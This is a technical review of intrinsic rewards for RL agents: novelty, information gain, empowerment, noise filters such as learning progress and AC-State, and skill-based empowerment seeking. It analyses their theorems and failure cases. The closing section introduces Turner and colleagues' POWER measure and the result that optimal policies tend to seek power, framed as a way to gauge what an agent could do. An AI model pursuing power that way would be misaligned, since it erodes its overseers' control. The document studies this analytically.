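Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information plus a term that encourages exploration, although Park and colleagues present METRA's objective as an alternative to mutual information. A simpler method that Zheng and colleagues built on this interpretation performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. If they are right, METRA works because it rewards both coverage and control.

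### Ice, lava and three motives

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared rewards for exploration and control in a single grid world. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. Lava ends the episode, and ice makes the agent slip at random. The agent starts in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. It can reach the larger area beyond the gap by a short route across ice or a longer one on firm ground.

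They tested three rewards:

- Novelty is $-\log$ of the share of visits a state has received. Its average over an agent's visits is the state-visitation entropy, so it's the closest of the three to a coverage score.
- Information gain is how much the agent expects the next observation to change its model of the world.
- Empowerment here covers a single action and the state that follows it.

A rarely visited ice cell is as novel as a rarely visited floor cell, because novelty depends only on the number of visits. The ice cell's empowerment is low because the agent's action is a poor predictor of where it will slide.

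The first agent kept a table of every transition it had seen and ran for 10,000 steps. With empowerment as its only reward, it stayed at the start and never died. The definitions suggest why. On an ordinary floor cell, the three actions lead to three different outcomes, which gives the maximum of 1.58 bits, as on the ring. In a cell the agent has never visited, its model predicts the same outcomes for every action, so it estimates zero empowerment there. Familiar states therefore score higher than unfamiliar ones, as with the ten skills in one room.

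The agent seeking information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept trying to learn how the ice behaves and slid into the lava. In theory, information gain fades once the agent knows the odds of each slide, but it faded too slowly to keep the agent safe.

Adding information gain to empowerment worked better. This agent explored most of the world, avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there, and discovered more states per death. Information gain draws the agent onto unfamiliar floor. As the agent learns, information gain shrinks, leaving empowerment, which is high on floor and low on ice.

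The combination helped the second agent less. This agent was built on DreamerV3 and learned its own description of the world from images. With empowerment alone, it explored the whole starting room but didn't pass the gap. Rewarding novelty doesn't guarantee even coverage, since here it produced the least varied observations of any reward. Small changes in the agent's description of the world kept making familiar places count as new.

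Mantiuk and colleagues then trained this second agent in four simpler kinds of world and tested it with a task reward in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for predictable worlds, while empowerment prepared it better for random ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as either of their parts. In a harmless world with randomly moving walls, the information-gain agent had highly varied observations during training but almost never reached the goal, because it stayed near the start and watched the walls move.

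## Ways to count only what the agent can influence

The agent that stood watching the walls move got credit for variety it did not cause. Researchers have proposed several ways to exclude this variety from the score. The least strict methods discount whatever the agent cannot learn to predict. Stricter methods count only the variables that the agent's actions affect, and the strictest estimate control directly and train the agent to seek it.

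### Discounting what the agent cannot learn

Ensemble disagreement is the kind of reward that kept working on the noisy grid tasks in the CIG comparison. Several networks each predict what comes next from the current observation and action, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. This variance fades for random static.

Learning-progress monitoring needs only two networks. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of mistakes. One network predicts the next observation. The other estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward at step $t$ is

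$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current squared error and $g(o_t,a_t)$ is the estimate of the earlier one. In front of static, training doesn't help, so the two terms are about equal and the reward averages out near zero. In a room whose layout the network is still learning, the error falls and the reward is positive.

Hou and colleagues relate the reward to information gain, meaning how far new data shift a probability distribution over the network's parameters. They prove that, under their assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which seems too strong, because with only a lower bound, the reward can be large when the gain is small. This can happen when the best-fitting parameters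 had a very low probability before the new data, so even good evidence for them barely shifts the distribution.

The method was tested on a small control problem, a car in a valley, with 100 bins of position and velocity to visit. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| What the agent's reward measures | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, noise on demand |
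|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among an ensemble | 91% | 61% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network (RND) | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 91% | 13% |

Noise reduced the learning-progress agent's results the least. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is small compared with the variation in its own results, which was about 15 percentage points across five runs. In a three-room maze with 2,176 states, the learning-progress agent visited 1,434 states when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. In both cases, it visited more states than any other method in the comparison.

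*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) filters noise differently. For example, a player who bets that a die will show a six cannot predict a loss, but after losing can infer that the die showed another number, which made the loss certain. One network extracts from each outcome the part that could not be predicted from the state and action. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and that extracted part, and the remaining error becomes the reward. A penalty keeps the first network from passing on the whole outcome.

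All of these filters depend on whether the agent can learn something, not on whether it can choose it. Suppose a television plays the same 256 pictures in a fixed order, whatever the agent does. The agent is rewarded for learning progress until it knows the order, even though it never has any control. If the agent can instead choose the picture with a number pad, it is rewarded until it knows which key shows which picture. The reward then disappears, although the agent still has all 8 bits of control.

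### Features that reveal the action

The last row of the table comes from a filter that does use the agent's actions. Its features, the network's internal description of an observation, come from an inverse-dynamics model. Burda and colleagues trained this kind of network to infer each action from the images before and after it.

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, measure novelty in such features, which they call the controllable state. The agent begins each episode with an empty memory and stores the features of every observation. Its reward for a new observation is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of similar entries in the memory. A second factor, based on RND, raises the reward for observations that are still unfamiliar across episodes. The result is a coverage score for a single episode, measured over features instead of raw images.

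Their test was the Random Disco Maze, a 21-by-21 grid in which every piece of wall changes randomly among five colours at each step. Even a hundred pieces of wall allow about $10^{70}$ colourings, so the agent practically never sees the same image twice. Walking into a wall ends the episode. With the learned features, the agent followed each corridor to its end, then backtracked, often by a few dozen steps, to find an unexplored branch. With features from an untrained network, it learned to avoid the walls but had no reason to travel, since stepping back and forth between two cells kept producing new colours. An agent with the RND reward didn't explore the maze properly either.

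The walls change regardless of what the agent does. If the agent can trigger the change, as with the television's shuffle button, the filter fails for the same reason it fails with the remote control in Burda and colleagues' maze. The model describes each picture separately before comparing the two descriptions, so how reliably it detects a change depends on how much detail it keeps. Suppose the features sort the 256 pictures into $k$ equal groups and record only the group. The model then misses a press whenever the new picture falls into the old group, which happens one time in $k$. It misses half the presses with two groups, but only one in 256 if each picture has its own group. Training therefore favours features that keep the entire picture, and the agent earns a novelty reward for each new one.

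Jarrett and colleagues likewise note that inverse-dynamics features can filter out random noise but may fail when the noise depends on the agent's actions. For example, in the task with the car in the valley, the agent with these features covered 91% of the bins without noise and 13% with it, the largest drop of the seven methods Hou and colleagues compared.

### Looking several steps ahead

The features can also leave out too much. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues mention environments where an action's effect takes more than two consecutive steps to appear. But features can omit too much even when every effect is immediate. If the eight cells of the ring are labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, opposite cells share a label. The change in label still identifies every move, because the label goes up by one for a step right, goes down by one for a step left (with 1 following 4), and stays the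 same if the agent stays. A model that predicts single steps could therefore be just as accurate with features that don't distinguish opposite cells. A novelty counter using those features would register no new states after the first four cells.

AC-State, the method of Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, separates such cells by looking further ahead. It receives an observation $x_t$ and another from $k$ steps later, and predicts only the first action in between. An encoder $f$ turns each observation into one of a finite set of labels, and training minimises

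$$-\log P\big(a_t \,\big|\, f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k\big)$$

with as few labels as possible. On the ring, two steps left from a cell labelled 3 lead to one of the cells labelled 1, and two steps right lead to the other. If both destinations have the same label, the first action is a coin toss for the model. If they have different labels, it's certain. Minimising the loss therefore forces them apart.

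Lamb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this procedure recovers exactly the part of the state that matters for control, including things like obstacles that the agent can't move but that limit what it can do. They assume that the state splits into a controllable part $s$ and a noise part $e$, that $s$ responds deterministically to actions, and that $e$ evolves by itself. They also assume that the policy collecting the data ignores the noise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first action was $a$, given observations $x$ and $x'$ that are $k$ steps apart, is then

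$$P(a\mid x,x',k) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,k)\,q(x'\mid s',e')\,P(e'\mid e,k)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,b,k)\,q(x'\mid s',e')\,P(e'\mid e,k)},$$

where $q$ is the probability of the observation given the two parts. The last two factors are the same for every action, so they cancel, and the best prediction depends only on $s$ and $s'$. The rest of the proof shows that no smaller set of labels works. For any two different controllable states, some starting point and some number of steps make the first action informative about which of them the agent reached.

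The shuffle button violates the assumption that the noise evolves independently of the agent. The next picture depends on whether the agent pressed the button, so the last factor would contain the action and no longer cancel. Moving the picture into the controllable part doesn't make the theorem apply, because that part has to respond deterministically and a shuffle is random. Lamb and colleagues note that only the proof needs determinism and that the algorithm can run without it. If run here, the algorithm would probably preserve the whole picture, for the same reason as before.

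AC-State worked very well in worlds that fit its assumptions better. In one test, a camera filmed a robot arm moving among nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys as distractions. AC-State identified all nine positions. A one-step model confused the left, centre and right positions of the middle row, much as it could confuse opposite cells on the ring. A network trained to reproduce the image confused positions that looked alike.

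Another test displayed nine mazes at once, each with its own agent. Given one agent's actions, AC-State recovered that agent's position and discarded the other eight mazes. In a harder version, a third of the actions sent the agent back to the corner where it started. A random policy stayed near that corner, but a planner that used AC-State's labels to pick rarely visited states as goals reached every part of the maze. A coverage score over the right variables can therefore guide exploration well.

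However, the finite set of labels is a serious restriction. Lamb and colleagues say it excludes continuous control and makes it infeasible to handle many-jointed arms or scenes with several objects. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach any controllable state from any other, so it doesn't apply where the agent can cause irreversible damage.

### Randomising the actions

AC-State's data come from a policy that ignores the noise. If the policy reacts to it, actions and noise become correlated, as with the drifter that always pushed in the direction the wind had just blown it. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, address this with a randomised experiment. They define the agent's sphere of influence as a set of observation variables. Variable $i$ belongs to it if, for some component $j$ of the action, some value $u$ and some delay $h \ge 1$,

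$$P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\,\big|\,\mathrm{do}(a^{(j)}_t = u)\big) \neq P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\big).$$

The "do" means that an experimenter sets the action to $u$, regardless of what the agent would have done. This differs from observing that the agent chose $u$, because whatever led to that choice may also have affected the variable.

Mutual information computed from ordinary records can rank a variable the agent doesn't influence above one it does. The proof is a small example in which a hidden cause $C$, with variance 1, drives both the agent's action $a = C + \xi$ and a distractor $d = C + \varepsilon$. The action drives a real state variable, $s' = \beta a + \eta$. The noise terms $\xi$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent and Gaussian.

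To put numbers on it, let $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 0.1, let $\beta = 1$, and let $\eta$ have variance 1.1. The action also has variance 1.1, so it carries $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + 1.1/1.1) = 0.5$ bits about the state variable. Its squared correlation with the distractor is $1/1.1^2 = 0.826$, which gives

$$I(a;d) = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.826) \approx 1.26 \text{ bits}.$$

The distractor scores two and a half times as high as the state variable, although no action can affect the distractor. If the experimenter draws the actions at random with the same variance, the distractor's score drops to zero and the state variable still scores half a bit.

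The example compares the action with the distractor's value at the same moment, but looking only at later values would not avoid the problem if the hidden cause persists. With a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next, the action still carries 0.99 bits of information about the distractor's next value.

The method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, works as follows:

1. Run 80 episodes of 200 steps with a simple wavelike policy that reacts weakly to the state, and another 80 with uniformly random actions.
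2. For each variable, compute how much it changes on average over 1, 5 and 10 steps.
3. Test whether these averages differ between the two sets of episodes, with a correction for the large number of tests.
4. Keep the variables that differ and hide the rest from the agent.

This takes 32,000 steps of experience and two to three minutes on one processor core. A standard learning algorithm then trains on the remaining variables with the usual task reward. Liu and colleagues tested the method in 12 settings, built from six simulated robot tasks with 6, 50 or 100 distractors. Some distractors imitated the statistics of real joint readings, while others drifted steadily over the episode as a reward might. All six tasks appeared with 50 distractors, with these average returns:

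| Task | All variables | Ranked by mutual information | Interventional test | True variables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Cheetah | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| Cartpole | 725 | 78 | 834 | 821 |
| Finger | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Walker | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In 11 of the 12 settings, Liu and colleagues count their agent as matching one that sees only the true variables. The match on the hopper is weak evidence, since neither agent learned the task. The reacher provides much stronger evidence. There, ranking variables by mutual information left the agent with almost no return, even though the experimenters gave the method the number of variables to keep. A multi-step inverse model included two distractors among the six variables it selected, which cut the return to 28.

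Three of the tasks also had a hidden cause that disturbed the agent's actions and drove 12 extra distractors. On average, mutual information included 8.5 of the 12 distractors, a multi-step inverse model included 3.4, and the interventional test included almost none.

The test measures how much a variable changes between steps, so it misses a variable when an action shifts its average level without altering the size of those changes. When Liu and colleagues added six such variables to each of three tasks, the test found almost none of them. It found all six when it also compared average levels.

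The definition also depends on where the agent starts. If the agent on the ring starts in a random cell, stepping right leaves every cell equally likely, so its position falls outside the sphere of influence even though the agent controls it perfectly. Starting from a fixed cell avoids this problem.

A bigger limitation for a coverage score is that the test gives a yes-or-no answer. It detected variables even when the agent's actions determined only about 5% of them, and it would keep all of such a variable, including the 95% that comes from outside. The shuffle-button television is also within the sphere of influence when it starts from a fixed picture, so all 8 bits of its picture would count.

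### An explorer against a controller

Choosing better variables doesn't change how coverage is scored, so an agent that wanders at random through the values of variables it can influence still gets the full coverage score, as the random mover does on the ring. Adversarial Surprise, by Fickinger and colleagues, builds some control into the objective by having two policies take turns controlling the same agent.

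The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps, and then the Control policy takes over. A simple statistical model, fitted afresh in each episode, estimates how likely each observation is. The Control policy receives more reward for likely observations, so it learns to bring the agent somewhere predictable. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of what the Control policy receives on its turn. The Explore policy therefore gains little by taking the agent to a television if the Control policy can move the agent away.

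Their theorem uses the formula that observation entropy equals state entropy plus average emission entropy. They call a state a dark room if its emission entropy is as low as any in the environment. They define the distance between two states as the number of steps needed to get from one to the other with certainty, in whichever direction takes longer. They assume that every state has a dark room exactly $T$ steps away, where $T$ is the length of the Control policy's turn, so the policy can always escape the noise by the end of its turn. They conclude that the agent comes within $T$ steps of every state.

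Fickinger and colleagues describe this as maximising state coverage, but the guarantee can be very loose. On the ring of eight cells with $T = 4$, every cell is within four steps of every other, so an agent that only visits one cell satisfies the guarantee. This outcome is likely in the idealised game, because the Control policy can make its final observation perfectly predictable by returning to the same cell from anywhere.

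The experiments showed wider coverage than the theorem guarantees. The test worlds had four rooms, some dark and some with randomly flashing lights, as well as keys, doors, and switches that stopped the lights. Adversarial Surprise visited all the rooms over training, and significantly more rooms per episode than the three methods it was compared with. The flashing lights distracted RND. An agent that only minimised surprise stayed in dark rooms or turned to face the wall. In the third method, one policy sets goals for another to copy, and random observations made the goals too hard to reproduce.

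The agent also showed signs of control. The Control policy first learned to go to a dark room. After the Explore policy learned to return to the lights, the Control policy learned to lock the door to keep it out. RND and the goal-setting method didn't even learn to flip the switch.

But the Control policy learns only one kind of control, getting back to somewhere predictable. A user who could choose between the two policies would have at most 1 bit of influence over where the agent ends up. The competition can also reward losing control when the assumption fails. If a trapdoor leads to a television room with no exit, the Explore policy's best move may be to drop the agent through it, because the Control policy can do nothing about the static.

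### Seeking states with many options

The most direct fix is to estimate potential empowerment and use it as the reward. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which trains two policies. A skill policy learns many distinguishable behaviours, and a seeking policy learns to reach states from which those behaviours lead to many different outcomes.

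Each training episode has two parts. In the experiments with simulated robots, the seeking policy acts for 100 steps and reaches some state $s_0$. The program then draws a random skill label $z$, and the skill policy follows it for 300 steps. A classifier learns to identify the label from the starting state and a later state $s_+$. The skill policy's reward is based on

$$\log_2\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s_+)}{p(z)},$$

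where $q$ is again the classifier's probability for the correct label and $p(z)$ is the label's probability beforehand, which was one tenth for the ten skills in the maze.

The average of this quantity is a lower bound on the skills' effective empowerment from $s_0$. The gap between the two is the average of

$$\sum_z p(z\mid s_0,s_+)\log_2\frac{p(z\mid s_0,s_+)}{q(z\mid s_0,s_+)},$$

which is never negative and vanishes only when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Effective empowerment in turn can't exceed potential empowerment. SEE averages the expected reward over eight random skills and pays the result to the seeking policy. Static adds nothing to this reward, because it doesn't help to identify the skill.

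The main experiment puts a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, in a closed arena with a ball. When the classifier received all 42 state variables, the seeking policy walked the ant to the centre of the arena and kept it there, and the skills then took it in different directions. Going to the centre makes sense because walls limit where the ant can go. When the classifier received only the ball's position, the seeking policy walked the ant to the ball, and the skills kicked and dribbled the ball in different directions. Two earlier methods for maximising empowerment barely moved the ant in the first case and didn't reliably bring it to the ball in the second. One sometimes made the ant kick the ball into a corner, where the ant has fewer ways to move it.

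Seeking control also produced coverage. During training, the skills moved the ball through 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares, although the reward did not depend on how many squares the ball visited.

The two policies depend on each other. When Ji and colleagues started both from the same place instead of letting one take over from the other, the seeking policy no longer reached the centre of the arena. This is likely because the skills were trained only near the start, so their estimates were unreliable elsewhere.

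SEE also worked with a robot gripper, which moved near a group of three blocks so that its skills could knock them in different directions. In Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, the agent unlocked seven or eight of 22 achievements per episode without a task reward, while the best earlier result for intrinsic rewards was about 5.5. The agent gathered materials, made tools, and early in training built shelters out of plants and crafting tables.

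The lower bound is less firm in practice than in theory. With the ant, the classifier trained on pairs of states from anywhere along a run, because it overfitted when it always used the state where the skill began. The reward also leaves out a normalising term early in training, since that term discourages exploration, and phases it in later so that the reward becomes an estimate of empowerment. Leaving the term out permanently gave the highest score in Crafter, more than nine achievements, but the reward then no longer estimated empowerment. Using the full term from the start gave far fewer achievements, so even a method built to measure control apparently benefits from exploring first.

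SEE also requires a designer to decide which variables count. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues included only the agent's inventory. If they had included its health, the agent would have had a reason to learn skills for lowering it. With the ant, a more flexible classifier that saw all 42 variables produced higher empowerment estimates for an agent that explored less.

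## Where empowerment also misjudges control

So far, this report has judged coverage by empowerment. But an empowerment estimate can rise while an agent does less, as happened with the ant. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove two theorems that support this use of empowerment, then construct worlds where it fails.

### What a high value guarantees

The centrality theorem concerns all the visitation distributions that an agent could produce from a starting state $s_0$, one for each policy. Call this set $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$. The theorem measures the distance between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

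$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as $p$ puts more weight on states that are unlikely under $q$. Potential empowerment is then

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \min_q \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The centre of the set is the distribution $q$ whose greatest distance to anything in the set is as small as possible. That greatest distance is the radius of the set, and it equals the potential empowerment. The best possible skills all lie exactly one radius from the centre, and their average is the centre.

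In the hall with four doors, an agent that chooses its own door can produce any distribution over the four rooms. The centre of this set of distributions is the uniform one, and a skill that always leads to the same room is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits away from it. If the wind determines which room the agent enters, the set contains only one distribution and the radius is zero.

Empowerment also measures how much the right label reduces the runs an agent needs. An agent that picks a label at random on each run needs four runs on average to end up in a given room, but only one if it uses the right label. Empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two numbers, here $\log_2(4/1) = 2$ bits.

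Ji and colleagues call states with a large radius central. In an empty 5-by-5 grid, the highest value is in the middle. In a grid where a key opens up more squares, the value is highest when the agent is in the middle and holds the key, so an agent that seeks empowerment fetches the key first. The theorem gives the size of the set of possible futures, not the state's place on a map, but that size is arguably what one wants to know about control.

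The adaptation theorem is about usefulness. Suppose the agent has already learned its skills, and someone then draws a random reward $r(s)$ for each of the $N$ states. The rewards are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $N$. (With this variance, splitting a state into two identical halves changes nothing.) The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. On average it earns

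$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \sum_s d_z(s)\,r(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $c \approx 0.8$ and the information is in nats, so the guarantee is about half the information. An agent with only one skill would average zero.

The proof compares each skill with the average of all the skills. Picking the better of the two earns, on average, half the size of the gap between their rewards. That gap is large when the skill's visits differ greatly from the average. The information can be large only if the skills differ greatly from their average. Together, these two facts give the bound.

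When the agent has working legs and four rooms to choose from, the best room gives an average reward of 2.06, while the theorem guarantees 0.69. If the wind determines which room the agent enters, both figures are zero. Ji and colleagues found in small test worlds that the bound gets tighter as actions become more reliable and looser as the number of targets grows.

Salge, Glackin and Polani hypothesized that seeking empowerment helps with a range of goals. The adaptation theorem confirms this for finite worlds with evenly spread rewards.

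### More bits, smaller reward

A lower bound doesn't show which of two states is better. Suppose that from one state, each of two skills always reaches its own target. From another state, each of three skills reaches its own target 80% of the time and each of the other two targets 10% of the time. All rewards have variance 1.

| Starting state | Control | Average reward of the best skill |
|---|---|---|
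| Two targets, always hit | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| Three targets, hit 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 0.59 |

The state with less control earns more, because a third chance at a good reward is worth more than the lost reliability.

Ji and colleagues make this point with skills that hit their targets 77% of the time, but they give the three-target state rewards with variance 3 and the two-target state rewards with variance 2. With equal variances, the three-target state would earn 0.55, just less than the two-target state. The point still holds, but their example needs skills that hit their targets slightly more often.

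### Many bits in a tiny space

The adaptation theorem assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently, so neighbouring states can have very different rewards. In a continuous world, neighbouring positions usually have similar rewards, so the guarantee does not hold.

The counterexample has $K$ skills. Each moves the agent in one step to its own target point, where the agent stays. The agent's position identifies the skill unless the clock stops before the agent has moved, so the skills carry $\gamma\log_2 K$ bits. This figure doesn't depend on where the points are, so Ji and colleagues put them all inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$.

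An agent with 1,024 target points in a ball of radius one millimetre has 9 bits of empowerment when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the choice of skill changes the reward by at most 0.0018. Using a continuum of target points makes the empowerment infinite but leaves this limit unchanged.

Such an agent needs perfect precision. Salge, Glackin and Polani note that real systems always have noise, which keeps empowerment finite. A simulated deterministic system has no natural noise level, so its empowerment can be as large as the logarithm of the number of action sequences.

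Noise makes empowerment finite, but the value still isn't a meaningful measure of control. For the agent on a line, it is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+P/\sigma^2)$, which depends only on the size of the movement relative to the error. A twitch of about a millimetre with an error of a thousandth of a millimetre gives 10 bits, while a walk of about ten metres with an error of one metre gives 3.3 bits.

### Choices that no reward depends on

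The guarantee can also fail in a finite world if some patterns of reward are more likely than others. Ji and colleagues show that the bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the reward pattern that varies least. If some pattern never occurs, this factor is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

To show that the gain can vanish, they use the same $K$ skills with a reward pattern that doesn't distinguish between them. For example, every target could give the same random reward. The agent still has $\gamma\log_2 K$ bits of control over where it goes, but choosing its destination doesn't increase its reward.

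An agent that seeks empowerment may therefore favor states where it has many options that don't affect the reward. Suppose one room has a dial with 1,024 positions that affects nothing else, and another has a switch that turns a reward on or off. The dial offers 10 bits of empowerment and the switch offers 1, so the agent goes to the dial. Coverage has the same problem, because visiting every position of the dial equally often also scores 10 bits. A score that ignores the task can't distinguish the choices that will matter for it from those that won't.

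### The alarm and the display

Viteri and colleagues show that an empowerment maximiser can also pass up knowledge. Their environment is a machine whose alarm may go off a single time, at a moment the agent can't predict, or may stay silent forever. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine's mode:

- In inspection mode, the machine reveals at the start whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
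- In play mode, the agent learns nothing at the start, but the display stays on and responds to its actions.

After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. On a display step in play mode, the agent's action determines whether the digit is 0 or 1, and a coin toss determines its colour. On an alarm step in either mode, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing. The agent can't affect the alarm.

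If the agent picks its digits evenly, the display has 2 bits of entropy. Empowerment correctly leaves out the colour and counts 1 bit. It is zero on alarm steps and whenever the display is off. An agent that inspects with probability $s$ keeps its display with probability $1-s$ and has control on half the steps, so its long-run average is

$$\frac{1-s}{2}\ \text{bits per step}.$$

Only an agent that never inspects reaches the maximum of half a bit. Viteri and colleagues prove that the preference holds for action sequences of any fixed length and for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

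An agent that skips the inspection will hear the alarm if it rings, but no length of silence can show that it never will. If the agent has to say whether the alarm will ever ring, its worst-case probability of error is also $(1-s)/2$, so each hundredth of a bit of average empowerment adds a percentage point to the error. The inspecting agent loses no information by not watching the display, because it knows how the display works and can simulate what it would have seen there.

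This loss is often much smaller than in the worst case. For belief-based rewards, Viteri and colleagues assign probability one half to the alarm never ringing and make each further delay half as likely as the one before. After ten silent alarm steps, the chance that it will still ring is only 1 in 1,025. The agent that skipped the inspection does badly mainly when it needs the answer early or needs one it can trust for every possible delay.

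It's also debatable whether empowerment has misjudged control here. The agent can change the digit, and knowing about the alarm wouldn't let it change anything else. Salge, Glackin and Polani say that empowerment is meant to identify good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work, and is not designed for exploration. So the alarm is mainly evidence against using empowerment as the only reward for exploring.

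Viteri and colleagues also tested a coverage-like score, a bonus for rarely seen observations. It does no better than empowerment over runs of 64 steps or more, where it also favours the display because the display shows more variety. Discounted information gain favours inspection.

### Twitching instead of walking

Similar failures also occur in practice. Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek empowerment with SEE and found that high mutual information didn't guarantee interesting behaviour. For example, when the ant's classifier always used the state where the skill began, the classifier and the policies overfitted to small perturbations of the state. The information estimate was high, but the seeking policy hardly moved the ant.

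The more flexible classifier had a similar problem. SEE normally compares the two states through the difference between their learned descriptions, which favours sustained movement. The flexible version could use any feature of the pair. When only the ball's position counted, the flexible version's skills barely moved the ball. The ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 with the normal classifier.

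As a remedy, Ji and colleagues add noise to the classifier's input states, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the ant. By the line formula, a change of 0.01 in one variable then contributes only 0.03 bits. But larger body movements still count. Suppose a robot can set eight joint angles independently, each by about ten times the noise. Its posture then contributes 27 bits, while moving around an arena by about a hundred times the noise in each of two directions contributes 13.

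This is a reason to restrict the variables as well, as Ji and colleagues did. But then someone has to decide which variables matter, and Klyubin and colleagues wanted a utility function that didn't need to be redesigned for each task.

### Sensors, horizon and feedback

The choice of variables affects even very simple worlds. Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment for an agent in a grid with a box in the centre:

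- If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places.
- If it can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box.
- If the box is fixed, empowerment is lower near it, because it blocks the way. Sensing the box makes no difference.

The horizon, or how far ahead the agent looks, matters just as much. An agent in the middle of a closed 3-by-3 cell and one in an open field can both move to a neighbouring square in any of four directions or stand still, so over one step both have $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of empowerment. Over five steps, the agent in the cell can reach 9 squares and the one in the field 61, which gives them 3.2 and 5.9 bits.

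A very long horizon can also hide differences between states. In a 10-by-10 maze, an agent with 100 steps can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits everywhere and gives no reason to prefer one square to another. Overly rich sensors have the same effect. If the agent can also sense all its past actions, every sequence of five actions produces a different reading, and empowerment is 11.6 bits even in the cell. Salge, Glackin and Polani call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing, all-powerful agents see no meaningful structure in the world.

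Between these extremes, changing the horizon can change which state is best. Ji and colleagues computed potential empowerment in an 8-by-8 grid that a wall divides in half, with an opening in one corner. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a horizon of about two steps, the best places are in the middle of each half. With $\gamma = 0.95$, or about twenty steps, the best place is the opening.

Over longer horizons, it also matters whether the agent can react. This makes a large difference on the ring of eight cells where the wind replaces half the moves, although Salge, Glackin and Polani expected it to make little difference in most cases. Over a single step there is nothing to react to, and the agent has 0.33 bits of control either way. An agent that watches its position and corrects its course can keep 1.22 bits of control indefinitely. If it has to commit to a list of moves in advance, each gust adds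 an error that it can't correct. After twenty steps, its final cell is almost random whatever list it chose, so the choice of list gives it at most about 0.02 bits of control. The original definition of empowerment would then rate the ring as almost uncontrollable, even though an agent that can react is able to steer quite well.

### Using coverage to catch trivial control

Empowerment misjudges control in these counterexamples because it includes influence that is real but trivial. Coverage has the same flaw when it includes every joint angle. Noise, such as the display's colour or the wind on the ring, adds nothing to empowerment in any of these counterexamples.

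Coverage of a few well-chosen variables can nevertheless expose the problem. Divide an arena into one-metre squares and let $B$ be the square the agent is in. Then

$$I(Z;B) \le H(B),$$

so an agent that never leaves one square has no control over its location, even if its posture is worth 27 bits. The 1,024 target points in the tiny ball also count for nothing if they all lie in the same square.

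Ji and colleagues used such a check on SEE. Besides estimating information, they counted the squares visited and measured how close the agent came to the ball or the blocks. With the flexible classifier, the low count showed that the skills had little effect on the ball, which the information estimate alone could miss.

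## How far coverage can stand in for power

A count of the squares an agent has visited can show when its control is trivial, but someone worried about what the agent could do also needs to know its power. Power here means the ability to bring about a range of outcomes, including ones the agent hasn't tried for yet. Visits are much easier to record than power is to measure, so it is tempting to use the count as a proxy for power.

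### POWER as an average over goals

Money helps with many goals, while a person in restraints can pursue hardly any. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this everyday idea into a number. They draw a random reward for every state, work out the best an agent could do under those rewards, and average over the draws:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

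Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total that the best policy earns from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

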